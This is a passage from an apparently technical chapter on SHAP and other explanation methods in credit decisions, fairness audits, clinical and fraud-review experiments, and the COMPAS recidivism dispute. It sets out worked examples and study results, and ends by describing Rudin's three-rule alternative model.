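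The same approach can test for a characteristic that the model never receives. Suppose half the applicants live in postcode 0 and half in postcode 1, and the score is 10 times the postcode. A minority group makes up 80% of the people in postcode 0 and 20% of those in postcode 1. The auditor adds group membership to the features and explains the score of a group member in postcode 0, who scores 0.

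Marginal SHAP gives −5 to postcode and 0 to group membership. In conditional SHAP, knowing only that the applicant belongs to the group lowers the expected score from 5 to 2, because 20% of the group live in postcode 1. Once the postcode is known, group membership adds nothing. Group membership therefore gets the average of −3 and 0, or −1.5, and postcode gets the remaining −3.5.

An auditor who saw only the marginal value of zero for group membership might wrongly clear the model. Path-dependent TreeSHAP would also give group membership a zero, because it estimates conditional values from the model's own trees, which contain no information about a feature that was not used to build them. The auditor therefore needs a method that estimates conditional values using the applicants' records too.

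A negative conditional value does not prove discrimination either, because it would also appear if the score depended on something that fairly predicts repayment and happens to differ between the groups. When a model uses a forbidden feature directly, conditional SHAP can make the model look fairer than it is. Ter-Minassian and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends surgery for every man and no woman. Men in the example are also more likely to be eligible for surgery, so conditional SHAP attributes part of the decision to eligibility, even though the decision depends only on sex.

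Their paper also examines a stricter test, under which a person's result must stay the same if only the sensitive feature changes. A marginal value of zero is necessary to pass this test but not sufficient. For instance, a model might recommend surgery only to patients who are male and eligible. If all the reference patients are men, sex has a marginal value of zero for a male patient, because replacing one man's sex with another's changes nothing. The auditor should change the patient's recorded sex to "female" and run the model again.

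The simplest way to show a proxy's effect on a whole group is to compare average scores, which doesn't require SHAP. In the postcode example, the minority group averages 2 and everyone else averages 8. This 6-point gap is easier to understand than a SHAP value of −1.5, and it describes all the applicants instead of one. SHAP is more useful afterwards, when the auditor wants to know which features produce the gap.

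A recent rule change affects what American auditors can do with such evidence. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule in effect since 21 July 2026 removes the "effects test", also known as disparate impact. Under that test, a lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. Cooley lists no change to the duty to give reasons.

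The rule faces two lawsuits. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the first, filed in May, did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and that written arguments will continue until January 2027. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announces that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second on 29 October. Unless a court overturns the rule, showing that the use of postcodes disadvantages one group will not be enough to prove a breach of Regulation B.

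Developers can also build a model so that its explanations conceal a forbidden feature, which is another reason to test the scores directly.

### Different methods, different reasons

A lender also has to choose an explanation method, and the methods can conflict. In 2022 Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem and studied how often it occurs. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, the study compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means they rank the features in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

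Two explanation methods whose feature rankings have a correlation of 0.5 can lead a lender to give an applicant different reasons for a refusal. Suppose one method ranks the applicant's features as debt, late payments, age of accounts, income and savings, and the other ranks them as age of accounts, debt, income, late payments and savings, which gives that correlation. If the lender reports the top two, it will cite debt and late payments under the first method, and age of accounts and debt under the second.

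Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods answer different questions. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, while SHAP compares the applicant with the reference data, and the two results can differ even in sign, as the cancer trial section explained. A lender could reduce the conflict by first deciding which question the notice should answer. The study is now four years old, and a newer one shows that choosing a single method still does not settle which reasons the applicant is given.

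### The same method, run again

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the method fixed and examines how much its explanations change between runs. Its first example is an applicant from the German Credit data whom a neural network confidently classed as high-risk. One run gave savings, employment history and loan length as the top three features. Another run on the same model and applicant gave the state of the current account, existing credit lines and credit history. The two lists share no features, so the applicant would get entirely different advice depending on the run.

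The full experiment used three datasets and six types of model, including decision trees, random forests and neural networks.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Reference cases per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income (census records from Virginia) | 45,960 | 8 | 100 |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 100 |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 50 |

Randomness can enter during training, which may start from random weights or shuffle the data, and during SHAP, which draws a random sample of reference cases. Hwang and colleagues gave each stage its own seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They then varied one seed while holding the other fixed to tell which stage caused a change in the explanation.

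On the two small datasets, most of the variation came from retraining the model, while on ACS Income most came from the explanation. The researchers attribute this partly to the data having many dimensions, but ACS Income has only eight features, half as many as German Credit. A likelier reason is that ACS Income has so many training cases that the retrained models were nearly the same, which left the reference sample as the main source of variation.

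The reasons given to an applicant can vary because the model was retrained or because the explanation method uses random sampling. A lender can avoid the variation from retraining by explaining the particular model it uses. If the reasons change while that model stays the same, at least one list reflects chance in the sampling.

How serious the variation looks depends on how researchers measure it. A common measure is the distance between two sets of SHAP values, which is small when every bar moves only slightly. Hwang and colleagues also compared the sets of top features, using the Jaccard distance:

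$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{number of features on both lists}}{\text{number of features on either list}}.$$

Two top-three lists that share two features have a distance of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, and lists that share none have a distance of 1. By this measure the disagreement was much greater, often close to that of a randomised baseline. The baseline is made by randomly disturbing one ranking twice, so its lists are still related. The result therefore means that the top features moved about as much as in a noisy copy, not that SHAP picked them at random.

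In German Credit, one feature usually ranked clearly first and the others were almost tied, so small changes reordered them. A notice would therefore have been fairly stable if it gave one reason, but not if it gave four. In ACS Income, even the top features often changed places. Rankings were not much more stable for confident predictions (probabilities above 0.9 or below 0.1), because the SHAP values moved less between runs but were also smaller.

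A larger reference sample reduces this kind of variation. Suppose two features' true SHAP values are 1 point apart, and each value has a standard deviation of 20 points across reference cases. With 100 reference cases, the standard deviation of each average is 2 points. If the two averages vary independently, the features will appear in the wrong order about 36% of the time. With 10,000 cases, this happens about once in 5,000 runs. The extra computation seems worthwhile for a letter that may affect whether someone can buy a house, but a larger sample doesn't help determine which reference group is the right one.

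### Making a reason reproducible

Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist is for research papers. A lender that wants an auditor to be able to reproduce a reason on a refusal notice would have to keep a somewhat longer record:

| Record | What could change without it |
|---|---|
| The exact model and the applicant's data as scored | Retraining or a corrected field changes the score itself |
| The output explained, such as probability or points | The same feature can rank differently on another scale |
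| Marginal or conditional SHAP | Credit moves between correlated features |
| The file of reference cases | A new sample or comparison group reorders the reasons |
| Software version, number of samples and seed | Sampling changes the values between runs |
| The rule for turning bars into reasons | Grouping or cutting off features changes the notice |

If a model has five features that describe late payments, each may have a small attribution even though together they outweigh everything else. A lender that ranks single features could then leave late payments off the notice, while one that adds the five together would put them first. The lender should choose the groups before it sees any applicant's values. Otherwise someone could pick the grouping that gives the least embarrassing reason.

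Saving the seed lets an auditor obtain the same list again, but it doesn't make the list less arbitrary, so the lender should also repeat the explanation with other seeds and reference samples from the same group. If late payments are among the top four reasons in all 100 runs and savings in only 55, the lender can state late payments with confidence. Savings are nearly tied with another reason, and the lender should either use more reference cases or report both reasons. If the model has eight features, the lender also doesn't need to sample subsets of them, since covering all 256 subsets with 100 reference cases takes 25,600 runs of the model.

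### What the applicant could change

Many refused applicants mainly want to know how to get approved. A counterfactual explanation answers this directly by describing a change that would reverse the decision, such as "we would have approved you if your income were 30,000". In the usual form, a program looks for the case $x'$ that is closest to the applicant $x$ and gets a score of at least the pass mark $t$:

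$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge t,$$

where $d$ measures how large the change is.

The scorecard shows why attributions are a poor substitute for telling applicants what would get them approved. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, payment history was the main reason for the refusal. But raising it to the average would bring the score only to 95, which is still a refusal. If paying off a credit card raised the points for debt from 25 to 45, the score would be exactly 100 and the lender would approve the loan. Debt had the smallest shortfall in both comparisons, so a notice with only the top two reasons would not have mentioned it.

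The lender can also check a counterfactual easily by changing the field, running the model once and seeing whether the decision changes. This needs no reference data and doesn't require splitting a contribution among correlated features. A counterfactual is close to the kind of explanation that the EU Court of Justice suggested could be sufficient.

Counterfactuals are not unique either. The same applicant could reach 100 by gaining 20 points on payment history, or 10 each on payment history and debt. Which change counts as closest depends on $d$, and a program cannot determine whether this person would find it easier to earn more or to borrow less. Some changes are impossible, such as becoming younger, and others take years, such as having older accounts. Changes can also have side effects. A new job may raise the applicant's income but reset the length of employment to zero, so a counterfactual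 that changed only income would overstate how much the job would help.

With the model that multiplies income band by 10, an applicant in band 0 would get the correct advice to reach band 1. If the lender had used the equivalent postcode formula, the advice would be to move house. The two models give everyone in the records the same score, but their counterfactuals differ, as do their marginal SHAP values. Hwang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which retraining a neural network on the same data led to different counterfactuals.

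A counterfactual also cannot replace the list of reasons. If the lender's records wrongly show a missed payment, an applicant who is told only to pay off a card may never discover the error. American law requires lenders to give the principal reasons anyway, so a lender could list those first and then suggest one or two changes that are realistic for the applicant. The suggestions are useful only if they still hold when the applicant reapplies. A lender that replaces its model every few months would have to honour them for a stated period, or the applicant might pay off the card and be refused again.

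## Clinicians and fraud analysts shown explanations: what changed in their decisions

Doctors and fraud analysts usually see an explanation before they decide, whereas a refused credit applicant sees it afterwards. It appears next to a score they can accept or overrule. The explanation should help them tell good advice from bad, but it could also strengthen automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice without checking it properly. Testing which happens requires experiments that record whether people's decisions were correct, and many studies record only whether people liked the explanation.

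### Sound and biased advice in the same experiment

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment in *JAMA* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot keep up with the body's needs. Each description included the patient's symptoms, examination results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or the lung disease COPD was a cause. According to The Hospitalist, a trade publication, accuracy was the share of assessments with a correct diagnosis.

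The main comparison used eight of the nine cases. Clinicians judged two of them without a model's predictions and were right 73.0% of the time. The other six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see heatmaps on the X-rays, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

Each biased model relied on one irrelevant cue. One rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older, another rated heart failure as likely if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and the third rated COPD as likely if the X-ray was blurred. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

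| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy far more than the standard ones raised it. On these figures, a model without explanations would lower overall accuracy if more than about one in five of its predictions were biased.

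With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have had no effect or recovered more than half of the loss, but they clearly did not recover all of it. With the standard model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 1.5 points better, but the two intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance.

The experiment is strong evidence that clinicians follow bad advice and that these explanations didn't protect them from doing so. Clinicians using the biased models were slightly more accurate with heatmaps than without, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations made them more likely to follow bad advice.

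The result may not carry over to SHAP charts. A heatmap for the model that relied on age might highlight the patient's bones but could not show that age was the reason. A SHAP chart for a model with age among its inputs would have a bar labelled "age", which a doctor might find easier to question.

### Eight versions of SHAP, and no gain in accuracy

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested SHAP charts with 37 participants, who together made 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, two on credit and one each on income, card fraud and health risks in pregnancy. In each review, the participant saw a model's risk score and decided whether the case was a risk. Most reviews included an explanation from one of eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in absent features, and the rest had no explanation.

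The screen was otherwise always the same, with a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values, short written reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high", and a panel with the case's data. After deciding, participants rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and the explanation as clear or confusing. The analysis allowed for differences between datasets, models and participants, and in case difficulty.

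The results are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from having no explanation. The clarity ratios use the average explanation as the baseline instead.

| How the version fills in absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| With random values from the possible range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
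| From other cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| From other cases, one feature at a time | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| From similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From altered cases with a different result | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably changed accuracy, but three clearly raised participants' confidence, with odds ratios of 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58. The accuracy ratios for those three versions were all within 0.05 of 1. If a participant would report strong confidence in half of the cases without an explanation, a ratio of 1.58 raises that to 61%.

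The abstract describes the rise in confidence as consistent, which is slightly too strong. All eight ratios are above 1, but two, 1.02 and 1.11, are so close to 1 that they may reflect no effect.

The experiment was also too small to rule out moderate effects on accuracy. Each version had only about 415 reviews, if the researchers divided them evenly. If people get 80% of cases right without an explanation, their true accuracy with the conditional version could be anywhere from about 73% to 85%, based on the published standard error. The experiment could therefore have missed a gain of five points, which would matter to a bank.

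The clearest sign of automation bias in the data concerns the model's score rather than the explanation. For each unit of error in the score, on the study's scale, the odds of a correct decision fell by 81%, but the odds of higher confidence fell by only 20%. Some of the fall in correct decisions may be because cases that mislead a model also mislead people, but participants still had little sense of when the score was misleading them.

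Only five of the study's participants were professional fraud analysts, and only one of the five datasets was about fraud. Few participants said they knew the subject of the other four. The professionals were no more accurate than the other participants, although they usually decided faster. The study is therefore better evidence about people with technical training than about experts working on cases in their own field. Five of its seven authors work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company that has no obvious reason to want a finding that explanations fail to improve decisions. The researchers have released the measurements for others to check.

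### Quality scores and human judgement

Researchers seldom have the money to test every explanation method on people, so they score the methods by computer instead. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculated several of these scores for each of the eight versions. Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore features in order of their SHAP values and measure how quickly the model's confidence falls or rises. Sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the case changes slightly. Sparsity measures how much of the credit goes to a few features, on the theory that people find short explanations easier to use.

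None of the standard scores was associated with higher ratings for clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. The version that used cases with scores in a chosen range scored best on sparsity and insertion, but participants tended to find it confusing. The version they found clearest had one of the lowest insertion scores.

The screen layout may explain part of the result for sparsity. Every version produced charts with four bars, so a sparse explanation was not shorter to read. It probably had one or two long bars and some very short ones, which may have looked like weak support for the score.

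The finding is a good reason not to advertise a method as easy to understand because it does well on a deletion test. The test still has value, because it is meant to measure whether an explanation matches the model, and a correct explanation of a strange model may well confuse people. Clarity and confidence are also doubtful standards for usefulness, because in this experiment confidence rose but accuracy did not. The researchers could not meaningfully check whether the scores predict better decisions, since no version improved decisions.

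### Following advice and being right

Many medical studies measure whether doctors accept a model's advice. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They decided each case, saw a system's recommendation, and decided again. The recommendation came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with the chart and an explanation in clinical terms. Every doctor saw all three forms, in an order that varied between doctors.

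The experiment measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final decision} - \text{first decision}}{\text{recommendation} - \text{first decision}}.$$

A doctor who first orders two units of blood, sees a recommendation of six and changes the order to five has moved three-quarters of the way, a weight of 0.75. Among doctors in training, the average weight was 0.51 with the recommendation alone, 0.59 with SHAP and 0.73 when the clinical explanation was added. Among senior staff, the corresponding averages were 0.34, 0.57 and 0.73. Ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability also rose. In surgical departments, however, the average was about the same with the recommendation alone (0.48) as with the SHAP chart (0.50), and even the rise to 0.58 with the clinical explanation could be due to chance.

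The clinical explanation made the doctors follow the system more, which helps patients only if the system is right. The formula doesn't measure whether it is right, since the result is 0.75 whether an order of six units is correct or dangerous.

The connection between acceptance and accuracy is easy to work out for a yes-or-no decision. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the model is right, $a$ the share of right advice that people accept, and $b$ the share of wrong advice that they accept. People make the correct decision when they accept right advice or reject wrong advice, so

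$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a + (1-q)(1-b).$$

Suppose an explanation is merely persuasive and makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept the model's advice, both when it is right ($a$) and when it is wrong ($b$). If the model is right in 80% of cases, accuracy goes up by 6 points. If it is right in 30%, as might happen in a group of patients for whom it is biased, accuracy goes down by 4. An explanation that helped people judge the advice would raise $a$ without raising $b$, or lower $b$ without lowering $a$. An experiment that reports only total acceptance cannot distinguish persuasion from better judgement.

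In a University of Pavia thesis by Orlowska, clinicians saw SHAP or a tree-based explanation for a model that recommended either hospital or discharge for COVID-19 patients. They followed 86% of its recommendations, although only 50% were correct. Even if they accepted every correct recommendation, they also accepted 72% of the wrong ones. Orlowska calls this a possible sign of over-reliance. The explanations may not have been the cause, because the clinicians might have followed the recommendations just as often without them.

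### Experiments in which doctors did better

The best-known success for an explained model in medicine is Prescience, an operating-theatre system that Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2018) described in *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery*. Prescience predicts the risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerously low level of oxygen in the blood, in real time in patients under general anaesthesia, and lists the factors that raise or lower that risk.

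Anaesthetists predicted hypoxaemia better when they had this information. The researchers estimate that doctors who now anticipate 15% of events could anticipate 30% with the system's help, or about 2.4 million more a year in the United States. They say many of these events are linked to factors that doctors can change. This is a projection, not a count of events anticipated or prevented during real operations.

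Prescience gave doctors the score and the explanation together. Its benefit may have come entirely from the score, since the standard model in the *JAMA* experiment also improved accuracy without an explanation. Lundberg, Nair and their co-authors argue reasonably that the list of factors is useful in itself, because an anaesthetist who knows why the risk is high has a better idea of what to do. Testing this would require a group of doctors who saw only the score.

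Prescience has not led to widespread use of such systems. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) report in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that SHAP has become the dominant explanation method in their field, but that prediction models "remain largely unadopted at the bedside".

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford study, separated the effect of a model's estimate from that of its explanation. Nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images without help, 65 with the model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanations compared parts of the image with parts of earlier images, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like others seen at 30 weeks. They were not SHAP charts.

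| | No model | Model's estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |

The model's estimate produced nearly all the improvement. The further gain of 1.4 days with explanations was not statistically significant, but the study was poorly suited to detecting it. It had only ten participants, and the statistical test treated the two stages as if different people had taken part in each, which usually makes a change within the same people harder to detect. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so some of the gain could have come from practice.

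Participants became significantly more confident in their own estimates after seeing the explanations, but their trust in the model did not increase. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0, a drop that could be due to chance. After the study, participants were also less comfortable with the idea of using such a model in their own practice. Confidence in one's own estimate and trust in a model are different attitudes, and measuring one provides little information about the other.

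Individual participants varied widely around the averages. One agreed with the model on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, while another went from 97% to 69%. Participants who said the explanations helped them tended to improve, although earlier research on prescribing had found no such link. Age, experience and prior opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit.

With explanations, participants in this study under-relied on the model (didn't rely on it when it was more accurate than they were) about twice as often as they over-relied on it (relied on it when it was less accurate). The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so even with this help, participants were less accurate on average than if they had copied its estimate every time. Clinicians don't normally estimate fetal age by eye, though, so they may behave differently on a task they know well.

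*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) summarises an experiment in which radiologists who saw heatmaps made more accurate diagnoses than those who used the same kind of system without them. Those who saw heatmaps also overruled the model less often when it was wrong. In the formula above, both $a$ and $b$ seem to have risen, and the net effect was positive because the model was right often enough.

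### Why clinicians like SHAP charts

Clinicians' approval of SHAP is well documented. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German heart-care professionals, most of them cardiologists, about a prototype that predicts when a patient with heart failure is about to get worse. All saw the same patient's risk explained by a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a rule based on two laboratory values. Twelve ranked SHAP first. They liked its bars and colours, which were quick to take in and resembled displays they already used.

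Ten of the 15 also said the chart agreed with their clinical experience. One cardiologist approved because "I would also expect NT-proBNP to be most relevant", referring to a blood marker of strain on the heart. That reaction is sensible, but such agreement is weak evidence that a particular score is right.

Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases, and its explanation chart matches the doctor's expectations in 90% of the cases where the model is right and 80% of those where it is wrong. A matching chart should then raise the doctor's confidence that the score is right only from 80% to about 82%. A chart that doesn't match is more informative and should lower that confidence to about 67%. These numbers are invented, but real charts could easily behave this way, because the most important features are often the same for most patients.

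In the interviews, some participants seemed to read more into the chart than it shows. Nine said they learned something from it about how accurate the prediction was, although SHAP values are calculated without the true outcome. Eleven said it helped them judge when to trust the model. The model was trained on 173 observations of 118 patients, and Haas and colleagues state that it is not adequate for clinical use. One cardiologist said he would take the chart into account when choosing drug doses, which would make sense only if the bars showed causal effects.

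Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, heard similar views from seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. The researchers showed them alerts from a model that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert. In one case, the first method's main reason was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, but the second method did not list that sign.

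Twelve of the 14 clinicians interviewed said they trusted an explanation more if it fitted their own understanding of the patient. Conflicting explanations didn't worry them much as long as the alert was right, because they would examine the patient anyway. This is a good argument for using explanations in intensive care, where an alert leads to a check and not directly to a treatment. But all the alerts in the interviews were correct, and clinicians might stop tolerating conflicting explanations after a run of false alarms with convincing ones. Rahman and colleagues recommend studying predictions that conflict with what clinicians expect.

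Some developers treat users' approval of explanations as validation. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification* (2026), nine laboratory staff judged whether SHAP-based explanations matched their own reasoning, and agreement averaged 96.9%. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026) reports that 11 of 12 cardiologists thought a SHAP-based report increased trust in a model that detects abnormal heartbeats. The paper calls this survey a strong validation of the approach, but a note to the results says that the survey is not prospective clinical validation. Algeffari and colleagues are more careful, saying that their five clinicians' ratings should not count as evidence of clinical benefit.

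These surveys show that the people who would use the charts find them acceptable, but not whether a doctor would notice a wrong prediction. Explanations may make this harder for some doctors. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022) found in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* that health professionals generally welcomed explanations as a safety measure, but that a significant number of participants showed confirmation bias, favouring evidence for what they already believed, and relied on the model too much.

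### Training

Training can correct simple misreadings. One of the German cardiologists didn't know what a SHAP value was, and six participants mistook the counterfactual table for a series of measurements over time. A short explanation cleared up the confusion about the SHAP chart. Haas and colleagues recommend brief practical training with example patients, and think a detailed technical course could be a burden.

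The fraud study gives some reason to doubt that teaching people how SHAP works would be enough to prevent overconfidence. Almost half of the participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as high, and most already knew about Shapley values, yet their confidence rose without a gain in accuracy. The study adjusted for this knowledge but did not randomly assign training, so it can't rule out a benefit from training.

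A more promising form of training would have clinicians practise on cases that include some the model gets wrong, and tell them the true diagnosis after each one, so that they could learn which kinds of patient it misjudges. None of the experiments described here tested this. A general warning against trusting computers could backfire, since the sonographers in Oxford would have done better to trust the model more.

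### Design

The format of an explanation can change what people think of it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method among medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood and trusted the simpler method more, but much of this came from a preference for text over charts. The German cardiologists preferred charts because they found bars faster to read than sentences. A hospital therefore has to test a format on its own staff.

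More persuasive explanations may make a bad model more dangerous. In the blood-product experiment, the clinical explanation raised acceptance more than SHAP alone did, and nothing suggests that doctors would follow a recommendation less often when it was wrong. Designers who make explanations more persuasive need to test them on wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

The intensive-care clinicians suggested changes that address this problem more directly. Six wanted the system to show how certain it was and where it might be biased. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as the trend in a patient's breathing rate, instead of routine facts such as length of stay. Showing the model's certainty can help with borderline cases, and participants in the fraud study were already less confident when the model was less certain. But it doesn't protect against wrong predictions made with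 high certainty, which the biased models in the *JAMA* experiment could produce.

None of these studies tested whether clinicians can catch a biased model when its explanation names the feature responsible. The *JAMA* experiment used biased models but explained them with heatmaps, while the fraud study used SHAP charts but did not plant any biases. A combined experiment would give clinicians sound and biased predictions, with and without a SHAP chart, and count separately how often they accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. It would also have to be large, because the interval for the effect of heatmaps with biased models was about 10 points wide even with 457 clinicians. Halving that width would take roughly four times as many.

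Hospitals can look for such biases without waiting for that experiment. If a model rates pneumonia as likely in everyone over 80, an analyst who compares its predictions with those patients' confirmed diagnoses will find too many false positives. The analyst can do this before any doctor sees a score, whereas a doctor who sees one such patient at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern.

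## Recidivism and credit scores: when a simple model does as well

Outsiders can test a court's risk score by comparing its predictions with what people later did, but this does not show how the score is calculated. The best-known such score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. Its vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tried to find out whether the score depended on race, and critics of black boxes used the dispute over ProPublica's method to argue for replacing them with models that people can read.

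### ProPublica's stand-in for COMPAS

COMPAS rates a person's risk of committing another offence from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counting as low. ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

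These gaps could arise without race affecting the score directly, for example if one group had longer criminal records. ProPublica therefore fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a person's score was above the low category. Its inputs were race, sex, age, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person went on to reoffend. With the other inputs held equal, being Black multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.6.

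ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. That figure applies to men aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no prior offences and did not reoffend. In the regression, such a man has a 17.9% chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. For an otherwise similar man with five prior offences, the chances are 45.5% and 57.3%, a relative difference of 26%.

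### A curved effect of age

The regression describes COMPAS only if its form is roughly right. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argued that its form was wrong. The company's documentation describes the score as a weighted sum of the person's age, age at first arrest and several subscales built from a questionnaire. A person arrested for the first time should therefore have close to the lowest score for their age. If each year of age lowered the score by the same amount, these lowest scores would lie on a straight line when plotted against age.

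In the Broward data, the underlying score, before conversion to the 1 to 10 scale, falls more slowly as age increases. It falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The decline slows even more sharply for the separate violent offence score, from 0.205 a year up to about age 22 to only 0.025 a year after 48.

The shape matters because Black defendants in Broward County tend to be younger than white defendants. If a regression has the wrong curve for age, it can attribute some of the effect of age to race. Rudin and her co-authors say that ProPublica assumed a straight line, but ProPublica's published regression divides people into three age bands. The bands have a similar weakness. On the estimated curve, a 25-year-old scores about 0.8 points more than an otherwise identical 45-year-old, yet the regression puts both in the same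 band. If all the Black defendants in that band were 30 and all the white defendants 35, a formula that used only age would produce a gap of 0.22 points between the two groups, and the regression would attribute it to race.

The researchers then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Adding race lowered the typical error of boosted trees from 0.520 to 0.506 and made similarly small differences for three other methods. The researchers concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account.

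This conclusion is also uncertain, as Rudin and colleagues acknowledge, because only the company can check it. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use that go into the general score. One item is about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. If Black defendants face worse job prospects, their answers could raise their scores even if the formula doesn't include race. The age curve also doesn't change ProPublica's error rates, although Rudin's team found that a model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by that measure. They did show that two approximations, one with race and one without, can fit the scores about equally well, so a good fit cannot establish that COMPAS uses race.

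### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, turned this into a general argument. If an explanation always matched the black box, people could use the explanation instead. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. One that matches 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. Even a close match can mislead, because the explanation may reach the same predictions using different features, as ProPublica's regression may have done with race.

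The argument is strong against a stand-in for a whole model but weaker against local explanations, because a statement can be exactly true of one prediction without reproducing the rest of the model. A logical explanation, which lists feature values that guarantee a prediction whatever the other features are, is always true of its case, even when the model is far too complex to read. Exact SHAP values are also correct as defined, but they leave out most of the model, and in the lactate example two different models had identical values. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations, which seems a fair description of many SHAP charts.

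She also gives practical reasons for preferring a readable score. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge has to. A judge who can't see the formula may not know this, or may not know how much to adjust the score. Errors in the inputs are also hard to challenge. A parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez after a mistake on his COMPAS form, and he could not show that the mistake had affected his score because he had no access to the calculation.

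Her estimate of how often such mistakes occur is probably too high. She assumes that COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and with a 1% error rate for each, about 73% of forms would contain a mistake. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 paper, equivant objects that most of the 137 items record a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. The documentation that Rudin, Wang and Coker used supports this, linking only 26 items and two ages to the general score. At the same error rate, about 25% of forms would contain a relevant mistake with 28 entries and 3% with three, so a shorter model still has a clear advantage.

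### Three rules for predicting rearrest

Rudin's main example of an alternative has only three rules, which a judge reads from the top until one applies:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

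For everyone else the prediction is no arrest. A program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced the list from the Broward data by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{case } i \text{ is misclassified}] + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

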